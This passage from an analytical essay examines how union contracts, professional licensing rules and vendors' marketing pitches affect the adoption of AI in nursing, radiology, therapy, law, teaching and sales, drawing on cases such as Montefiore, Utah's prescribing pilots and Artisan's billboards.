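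That reply exposes a weakness in the clause. The union has to show that the software is AI and that the AI caused the cuts, but the evidence is held by the contractor, which never signed the contract. The dockworkers in Norfolk had a similar problem, because the port authority that bought the cranes was not a party to their contract.

The nurses' older rights may help them more. They could use their seniority to claim other jobs at the hospital, though some are retiring instead. According to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026), they have also filed a second grievance, alleging that managers are now doing work reserved for union members. To win it, they need to show who is doing the work, not how Datavant's software operates. No ruling on either grievance had been reported by early December.

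It is not yet clear whether patients have lost anything. Montefiore has a financial reason to argue their cases well, because the hospital does not get paid for care that an insurer refuses to cover. If refusals have risen since July, the nurses' warning was probably right. The hospital has the figures to check whether they have.

### Which clauses can a union enforce?

| Type of clause | Example | What the union has to show |
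|---|---|---|
| Notice | Studios must tell the writers' guild when they license scripts for AI training | That a licence exists and no notice came |
| Consultation | Montefiore must meet the union if AI reduces staffing | That AI was the cause and no meeting took place |
| Human decision | Montefiore may not require AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions | That the hospital pressed a nurse to follow the software |
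| Job protection | Staffing ratios at Allegheny General, seniority rights at Montefiore | How many nurses were on a shift, or who got a vacant post |
| Control of data or likeness | Actors must consent to a replica | That the actor never signed |

The easiest clauses to enforce are those that depend on something both sides can count or look up. Consultation clauses are weaker because an employer can hold the meeting and then do what it had planned. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposed the settlement of the New York strike, made this criticism of a nurses' contract with very similar wording, noting that management need only "meet and discuss, in good faith" ways to avoid job losses. None of these contracts is reported to contain a promise like the one New York's printers won, that current employees would keep their jobs whatever the machines could do.

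In late 2025 an arbitrator enforced AI clauses in the news organisation Politico's contract with its journalists' union, the PEN Guild. The arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract by introducing two AI products without the required notice and human oversight. One of them had published live summaries of political events in the summer and autumn of 2024, more than a year before the ruling.

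Work can disappear while a dispute continues. The Montefiore nurses lost their positions in 45 days, and their first grievance was still unresolved almost five months later. The East Coast dockworkers' contract, by contrast, generally requires the employer to wait for the arbitrator's decision before bringing in a disputed machine. A union that can't win a ban might do well to ask for a rule that nothing changes until the arbitrator decides.

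Consultation can still be useful if it starts early. In 2025 Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of unions representing about 62,000 of its workers agreed to set up a national AI task force with five members from each side. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), who observed the talks, report in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* that the unions wanted a say from the moment managers first define a problem that AI might solve. Management worried about confidentiality and pointed out that people throughout the organisation make technology decisions. The two sides left it to the task force to work out how early involvement would operate. The task force can share information about planned systems and make recommendations, but it has no veto.

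Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but their judgment was not independent, because in 2024 Kochan had presented both sides with a framework for involving workers. Most of the work of implementing the agreement also still lay ahead. Few other employers could match Kaiser's 29-year partnership with these unions.

### How licensing decides what a company can sell

A company whose software prescribes without a doctor needs an exemption from the licensing laws before it can sell the service. Utah grants such exemptions for limited trials. In its Nolla Health pilot, the AI can choose from a short list of acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. The doctors' role shrinks in stages:

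1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

These thresholds can catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If doctors find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, because an error that common would go unseen about one time in twenty. After 500 clean cases, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, whose side effects are usually mild and easy to notice, but it would be far too high for a heart drug if the errors were dangerous.

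Doctronic's renewal chatbot covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions. To support its application, the company gave the state a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched doctors' plans 99.2% of the time. That result is encouraging, but choosing a treatment for a sore throat is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a blood-pressure drug. The state medical board objected, as did the American Medical Association, which warned that prescribing without doctors' input put patients at risk.

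Doctors had some income at stake, since a renewal can require a paid visit. They could also point to a real danger that, without a visit, a new problem might go unnoticed. The pilots could help settle the question if Utah publishes how often the software was wrong and how many patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine.

### AI therapists and insurers' decisions

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 for each violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, keeping records. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members include many therapists, supported the law. Nevada passed similar restrictions the same year.

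Supporters of such laws could cite alarming cases. Early in 2025 the American Psychological Association warned federal regulators about chatbots that pose as therapists. It described two teenagers who had used an app for chatting with invented characters, rather than a product designed and tested as treatment. One died by suicide and the other became violent towards his parents.

At least one such product has better evidence behind it. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, researchers at Dartmouth College gave about half of them Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in. The trial therefore does not show that Therabot is as good as a human therapist, or that it would be as safe without supervision.

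The Illinois law provides no way for a product like Therabot to be sold as therapy, even if testing shows that it works. People in Illinois can still discuss their depression with a general chatbot that is not advertised as a therapist. The law may therefore be hardest on the companies most willing to test their products as treatment. In 2025, Utah instead let companies offer mental-health chatbots, but it required them to tell users that they were talking to a machine and restricted the sale of users' data.

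California's limits on insurers' use of AI are harder to explain as protection of doctors' jobs. Since January 2025, a doctor or other qualified clinician, rather than AI alone, must make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The California Medical Association sponsored the law. Doctors lose money when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, so their interests here were close to their patients'.

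The evidence behind the concern also suggests that a human decision may not be enough. ProPublica reported in 2023 that licensed doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. California tried to deal with this by requiring the clinician to consider the individual patient's circumstances, but it is difficult for outsiders to check whether the clinician has done so. Such a law also would not have saved the jobs at Montefiore, because it covers the insurer's decision and not the hospital's argument for the patient.

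The medical association and the California branch of the service workers' union SEIU also jointly sponsored a law, in force since January 2026, that stops AI products from implying they hold a health-care licence. California legislators considered several more bills on AI in health care in 2026 (Bye, 2026, *Growing use of AI tools has some medical providers on edge*).

### Software that gives legal advice

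US states forbid the *unauthorised practice of law*, which broadly means that only a licensed lawyer may give someone legal advice about their own case. A company can usually sell a blank form, but it takes a legal risk if its software tells a customer which form to use and what to write in it.

This line was disputed long before generative AI. In 1999, in a case brought by a committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court, a federal court banned the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and produced documents such as wills. Within months the Texas legislature changed the law to allow such software if it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court then lifted the ban.

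DoNotPay, a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", met the same rules in 2023. It planned to have a defendant in traffic court wear an earpiece through which an AI would tell them what to say. Its chief executive dropped the plan after state bar officials, by his account, threatened to have him prosecuted. Lawyers were protecting their own business, but they also had reason to doubt the product. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000.

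### When incumbents run the board

The US Supreme Court considered the conflict between protecting the public and protecting income in a case about teeth whitening. Dentists in North Carolina had been earning substantial fees from whitening when salons and mall kiosks began to offer it for less. The dentists complained to the state's dental board, but few mentioned harm to customers, and most were mainly concerned about the low prices.

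Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth-whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, many of them with a warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The businesses left the market. The FTC then accused the board of breaking competition law. The board replied that it was a state agency, and that federal competition law does not apply to a state's own decisions.

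In 2015 the court ruled 6–3 against the board. A board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in the same market.

Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the board was a state agency and that this should have been enough. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners for more than a century, partly because practitioners understand the work. The majority's rule lets states keep that expertise if someone without a stake can overrule the board.

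The decision soon affected software. Later in 2015 LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, sued North Carolina's state bar for $10.5 million under competition law. They settled that October, agreeing that LegalZoom could keep selling in the state if a local lawyer reviewed its templates and it told customers that the templates did not replace a lawyer's advice.

A medical board could face similar trouble if it ordered a company to stop selling software that clears normal X-rays. If practising doctors held most of the seats and no state official reviewed the order, the company could challenge it under competition law, and the board would have to defend it without the state's immunity. If the board had good evidence that the software missed cancers, it would be in a much stronger position than the dentists were.

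But the decision covers only what a board does on its own authority. A state legislature can still pass the same ban, and competition law generally does not stop a profession from lobbying for it. A company could not use the dental decision to overturn Illinois's ban on AI therapy, because the legislature passed that ban. Utah's medical board was also legally safe when it asked the state to halt the prescribing pilot, because it left the decision to the state.

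## How do AI companies pitch products to people they may displace?

Some AI companies promise professionals help with their work, while others sell to employers or clients who do not need the professionals' agreement. A company can choose between these approaches even if it cannot change a licensing law or a union contract.

### An assistant for the expert

Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* is typical of the assistant pitch. The company, which sells reporting software to radiologists, published the article in 2026 after Mitchell Katz talked of replacing many of them in New York's public hospitals. The article argues that software can detect an abnormality, but a radiologist has to decide what it means for the patient.

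Pitching AI as an assistant makes sense when radiologists can refuse to use it. Kaustav Bera, one of 12 radiologists the company interviewed, said early AI firms "really didn't take the radiologist's point of view" and frightened radiologists by trying to appeal to other doctors instead. With an assistant, a licensed person still signs the report, so the vendor also avoids the stricter rules for unsupervised software.

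But an AI assistant may not save much time. Rhett Smith, who reads scans remotely from Utah, told Rad AI that AI "speeds up the process slightly", because he still has to read each X-ray himself. That would disappoint a hospital that wants to cut its wage bill.

Some of the evidence for this strategy is historical. Cancer doctors accepted ONCOCIN, which let them overrule its advice, although it also saved them paperwork. The rest comes from a vendor, Rad AI, which chose which radiologists to quote. The experiment by Merritt and colleagues did not test this kind of reassurance.

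### Starting with work that people dislike

At Advocate Health, a large US hospital group, nurses use AI that drafts their notes while they talk to patients. The Fierce Healthcare opinion article *AI won’t fix nurse burnout. Nurses will* reports that 65% of the nurses using the tool turn it on at least six times a shift, and more than 80% say it saves them meaningful time.

People give up work more easily if they never wanted it. Doctors welcomed ONCOCIN's printed notes, and English lawyers readily gave up the first reading of documents. Pitching a product as a way to hand off unwanted work therefore has better historical support than most strategies.

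Advocate's own figures are weaker evidence because they cover only nurses who use the tool. If half of the nurses with access never turned it on, the frequent users would be about a third of the total. The article credits the high use to nurses' help with the design, but nurses might use a tool they had no part in designing just as much if it saved them as much typing.

The pitch also doesn't specify who gets the saved time. If twelve nurses each save an hour in a 12-hour shift, the hospital could give patients twelve more hours of attention or run the ward with eleven nurses. A vendor's promise about "time savings" would not rule out the second choice, though a staffing ratio like the one at Allegheny General would if the ward was already at the minimum.

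### Serving people who get no service

Niketa Chotai, a breast radiologist in Singapore, teaches AI in breast imaging through a network of about 9,000 to 10,000 radiologists in nine countries. She told Rad AI that AI could extend diagnosis to places with far too few radiologists. Nobody in those places loses work to the software, and its readings should be compared with very late readings or none at all.

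The trial of AI eye tests for young people with diabetes is experimental evidence that patients can benefit from this approach, but it did not measure whether eye specialists were more willing to accept the product.

One problem is that places without specialists often have little money to buy software. Another is that a vendor can later sell the same software to hospitals that do have specialists. The two sides may also disagree about whether a shortage exists. Wells and Park argue that the United States has no shortage of nurses. If they are right, some hospitals that buy AI to fill a gap could have hired nurses instead.

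### Asking workers to help with the design

Diaz describes Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic as employers that give workers a say in AI tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *To build trust in AI, involve nurses early, leaders say* reports that nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified contracts that give them a voice in introducing new technology. Nurses at the University of California's hospitals sit on committees that evaluate and select products, according to UC Health, their employer.

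Nurses can often see in advance where a tool will fail. Nursing leaders told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that some hospitals had launched tools without asking nurses and then run into problems on the wards. Vendors have begun to bring in nurse leaders as employees or advisers, but they also have to overcome distrust. In a survey cited by Becker's Hospital Review, 59% of respondents had little or no trust in AI for clinical decisions.

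Few nurses take part, however. McGaffigan, a speaker who had surveyed hundreds of nurses and nurse leaders at recent talks, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Why It Is Crucial to Involve Nurses in AI Development Processes* that very few had been meaningfully involved. A company can also choose advisers who already like its product. Even a representative committee may have no power to refuse a tool. Kaiser's national task force, for example, has no veto.

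Workers who help design a product also teach the company how they do their jobs. This improves the product but may make the workers easier to replace, as in the model by Cullen and colleagues. So far, support for the claim that involvement increases adoption comes mainly from statements by employers, vendors and nursing leaders. A hospital group could test the claim by involving nurses from a randomly chosen half of its wards in the design and comparing how much each half used the finished tool.

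### Paying for a union's training centre

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, announced a $23 million National Academy for AI Instruction in New York. Microsoft is giving $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000, according to Fortune (2025). The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the country by OpenAI's estimate.

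That is less than $60 per teacher, a low price for introducing so many potential users to AI. The companies will also gain a "wealth of information" about fitting their products to classrooms, according to Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025). The union wanted influence in return. AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) gives the union's reason as "strategic necessity, not blind trust" and says it wanted technology that "supports, not replaces, our people".

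The union's California affiliate, CFT (2025), passed a resolution in October calling the money a "massive conflict of interest". CFT feared the partnership would undermine teachers who were trying to keep AI from replacing librarians, classroom aides and eventually teachers. Teachers' unions in Los Angeles and San Francisco had passed similar resolutions the month before.

The union opposed the companies despite their money. In May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for a ban on AI tools for elementary school pupils and a tax on big technology companies (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*). Weingarten said the companies had kept their promise to stay out of the academy's curriculum, but had been slow to accept its privacy and safety standards because doing so would mean changing their products. In July the union's delegates voted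 to seek AI protections in labour contracts (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*).

Microsoft accepted the standards in a binding agreement in September, and AFT (2026) announced a similar agreement with Anthropic on 9 November. Anthropic had already pledged in July to follow the union's guidelines in its Claude for Teachers programme. In August, it had to clarify that teachers who uploaded students' work without their district's approval might still break federal privacy law, as Sparks (2026) noted in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*.

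The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bars a company from training AI on students' or teachers' data, except for narrow safety purposes. School districts can write its terms into their own contracts. The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it. It does not cover general workplace software, even if a school uses it.

The main terms Sparks lists include nothing about jobs. The standard describes AI tools as supporting educators and requires companies to allow human review of AI decisions. A school could meet that requirement and still employ fewer aides. The union would have to negotiate job protection with the districts, because they employ the teachers.

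It is too early to know whether the partnership has increased the use of AI in schools. New York City introduced a one-year ban on most students' use of AI at about the same time as the Microsoft deal, and Michael Mulgrew, the city's teachers' union leader, supported both. The history of the West Coast docks supports paying a union, but employers there paid for a contractual right to use machines, and the money went to the workers. The academy's funding pays for training and does not increase if AI saves schools money.

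### Selling to the boss

Artisan sells Ava, an AI sales agent that finds potential customers and writes to them. The company told employers that Ava needed "no human input" and cost 96% less than a person in the same job, as reported in Government Technology's *Who is behind the 'Stop Hiring Humans' billboards in San Francisco?*. Artisan put the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans" on billboards in San Francisco, London and New York. According to BusinessCloud, one London advertisement added that its AI workers "don't 'WFH' from Ibiza".

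Sales managers can buy such software without asking their staff, who usually have neither a licence nor a union to protect them. Anger at Artisan's advertisements also helped spread them. IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities* describes death threats and calls to tear the posters down. Artisan's chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, told Startups Magazine that the aim had always been to "rage bait", and that the company's two best months had added more than $2 million in annual revenue.

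That is roughly what the billboards cost. *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* (Carmichael-Jack, 2026), an essay updated in August 2026, puts the spending in San Francisco and New York at $2 million. All these figures come from the company, and it may have won some of the customers for other reasons.

Artisan retired the slogan that August and announced that it was hiring its first human sales development representative, the job that Ava partly does. Carmichael-Jack wrote that the company had "outgrown" the slogan, and defended both decisions. Artisan probably also had a commercial reason to drop it, since an advertisement telling managers not to hire people is unlikely to win over those who run human sales teams. The company now sells tools for human sales staff as well, and its largest customer uses Ava alongside more than 1,000 of them.

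History supports selling to the employer when workers cannot block the machine, as with AT&T and its telephone operators. But the soccer-ball experiment shows that this approach can fail if the employer depends on workers to use the tool.

### Selling finished work to the client

A company can also bypass the employer and sell the finished service. In Utah, Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions for patients, so no doctor has to adopt it. An AI company could hire a few radiologists to check its software's work and offer hospitals finished reports. Dr. Lind's clinic would then lose business to a competitor, and her opinion of the software would not affect the sale.

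Google's success in taking over much of librarians' work is a precedent for this approach. The approach is harder in licensed professions because the seller needs an exemption or its own licensed staff, and usually has to answer for mistakes. Clients may also be poor judges of quality. A patient can tell that a prescription arrived quickly, but may not notice that it was the wrong one.

### What investors hear

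Investors want to know how much money a product could make. If the product does work that people are paid for, their wages are an obvious measure, but the same figure can alarm those workers. Artisan changes the emphasis of its messages depending on the audience.

| Audience | What Artisan tells them |
|---|---|
| Employers | Ava needs "no human input" |
| Visitors to the website of Y Combinator, an investor in Artisan | Businesses will "delegate meaningful work to AI employees across their organizations" |
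| The public and sales staff | "Ava is built to sit alongside humans, not in place of them" |

The profile on Y Combinator's site also says that people will set the direction, so the messages do not flatly contradict each other. Carmichael-Jack reconciles them by arguing that companies should use AI to get five times the output from the same team rather than the same output from a fifth of the team. That works only if there is enough demand, and sending potential customers five times as many sales messages will not give them five times as much to spend.

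Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026, it was reportedly preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market was more than $30 trillion. Nolan (2026) relayed this Wall Street Journal report in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. A total addressable market is the yearly revenue a company would earn if it captured its whole market, and Anthropic reportedly based its figure on all the work that AI models could do. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, described such a market as "essentially the labor market for that work output".

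Anthropic's public warnings may also appeal to investors. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* called the essay containing that forecast "a terrific sales pitch", though Amodei may also have meant it sincerely. Anthropic spoke to teachers instead about "responsible AI use in education" and the privacy of their data.

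The $30 trillion figure is a poor forecast of either sales or job losses. Anthropic's sales in July were running at about $65 billion a year, or 0.2% of that figure. The company would also have to charge less than people cost. If its products were 96% cheaper than people, as Artisan claims of Ava, $30 trillion of human work would bring in only $1.2 trillion. At that price, each dollar of sales could replace $25 of human work, so even a company with modest revenue could displace many people.

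### Is it honest to call the product an assistant?

"Assistant" may accurately describe what a product does today and still mislead people about the future. IBM's "quick moron" had the same problem. A radiologist deciding whether to use the software tomorrow only needs to know what it does now, but one deciding whether to spend a year correcting its drafts, or whether to buy into a clinic, also needs to know what the company is trying to build.

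In the Rad AI article, Rishi Seth, the company's chief medical innovation officer, writes that AI "hasn't yet crossed that threshold" of reading scans alone. Seth is honest to include "yet", which leaves open the possibility that it will. At least one of the radiologists interviewed, Carlos Anaya, took that possibility seriously and was setting up an independent practice in case AI became "so good that it's going to replace all of us".

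Vendors can reasonably say they don't know what will happen. A company that told radiologists in 2016 to expect replacement within five years would have misled them badly. Vendors also don't control whether employers use the time a product saves to cut jobs.

But a company does know its own plans, and it can tell users if it is preparing to seek approval for unsupervised use or training its next model on their corrections. Users can also tell from its pricing whether it has a financial interest in their jobs. A vendor that charges for each human user loses revenue when the employer cuts staff, while one that charges for each finished report does not.

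Pitching a product as an assistant is honest if the company is equally open about what it hopes the product will do later, but dishonest if it expects the product to take over the work, hides this from users and relies on their help to get there. Hiding the plan is also risky, because users can read what the company tells investors and may then become less willing to share what they know, as in the experiment by Cullen and colleagues.

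### What would make a promise about jobs believable?

When the teachers' union announced its agreement with Microsoft, Weingarten said that anything less than legally enforceable terms was "simply a wish list" (AFT). Promises about jobs are often much vaguer than such terms. Kaiser said in 2024 that it was working with unions to avoid displacing employees (Advisory Board, 2024), a promise that no particular number of lost jobs would break.

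A promise is easier to believe if workers can tell when it is broken and breaking it is expensive. Suppose Dr. Lind's clinic guarantees two years' pay to any radiologist it lays off in the three years after it buys the software. At the average US salary of $520,000, each layoff would cost the clinic $1.04 million, which would take two years of saved salary to recover. The guarantee should cover every layoff, whatever the reason, because it is hard to prove that AI caused one, as the nurses at Montefiore found. It wouldn't help the typist unless the owners extended it to her or him.

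Gain-sharing, which pays staff part of the savings from the software, would give them a reason to want it to succeed. The container royalty at the East Coast ports is a good model because both the employers and the union can count the cargo. A clinic could give all its radiologists a fixed share of the yearly savings, regardless of how many AI drafts each one rejects.

Carmichael-Jack writes that every customer he has watched had more people on its sales and marketing teams a year after buying Ava. Nobody can currently check claims like this, but Artisan could help by publishing staffing numbers for all its customers, including those that cancelled. A fair comparison would also need similar companies that did not buy Ava, because growing companies are more likely to buy sales software. The data should also count new junior hires separately.

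A vendor can't guarantee jobs at another company, but it can make binding promises about its own conduct. For example, it could agree to give a year's notice before selling a version that works without review. The teachers' agreement already includes one such useful promise. According to the National Academy for AI Instruction, the version Microsoft signed bans training AI with teachers' data, and the ban continues indefinitely after the agreement ends. Microsoft could still build a product that replaces some teachers, but it could not train it on data covered by the agreement.
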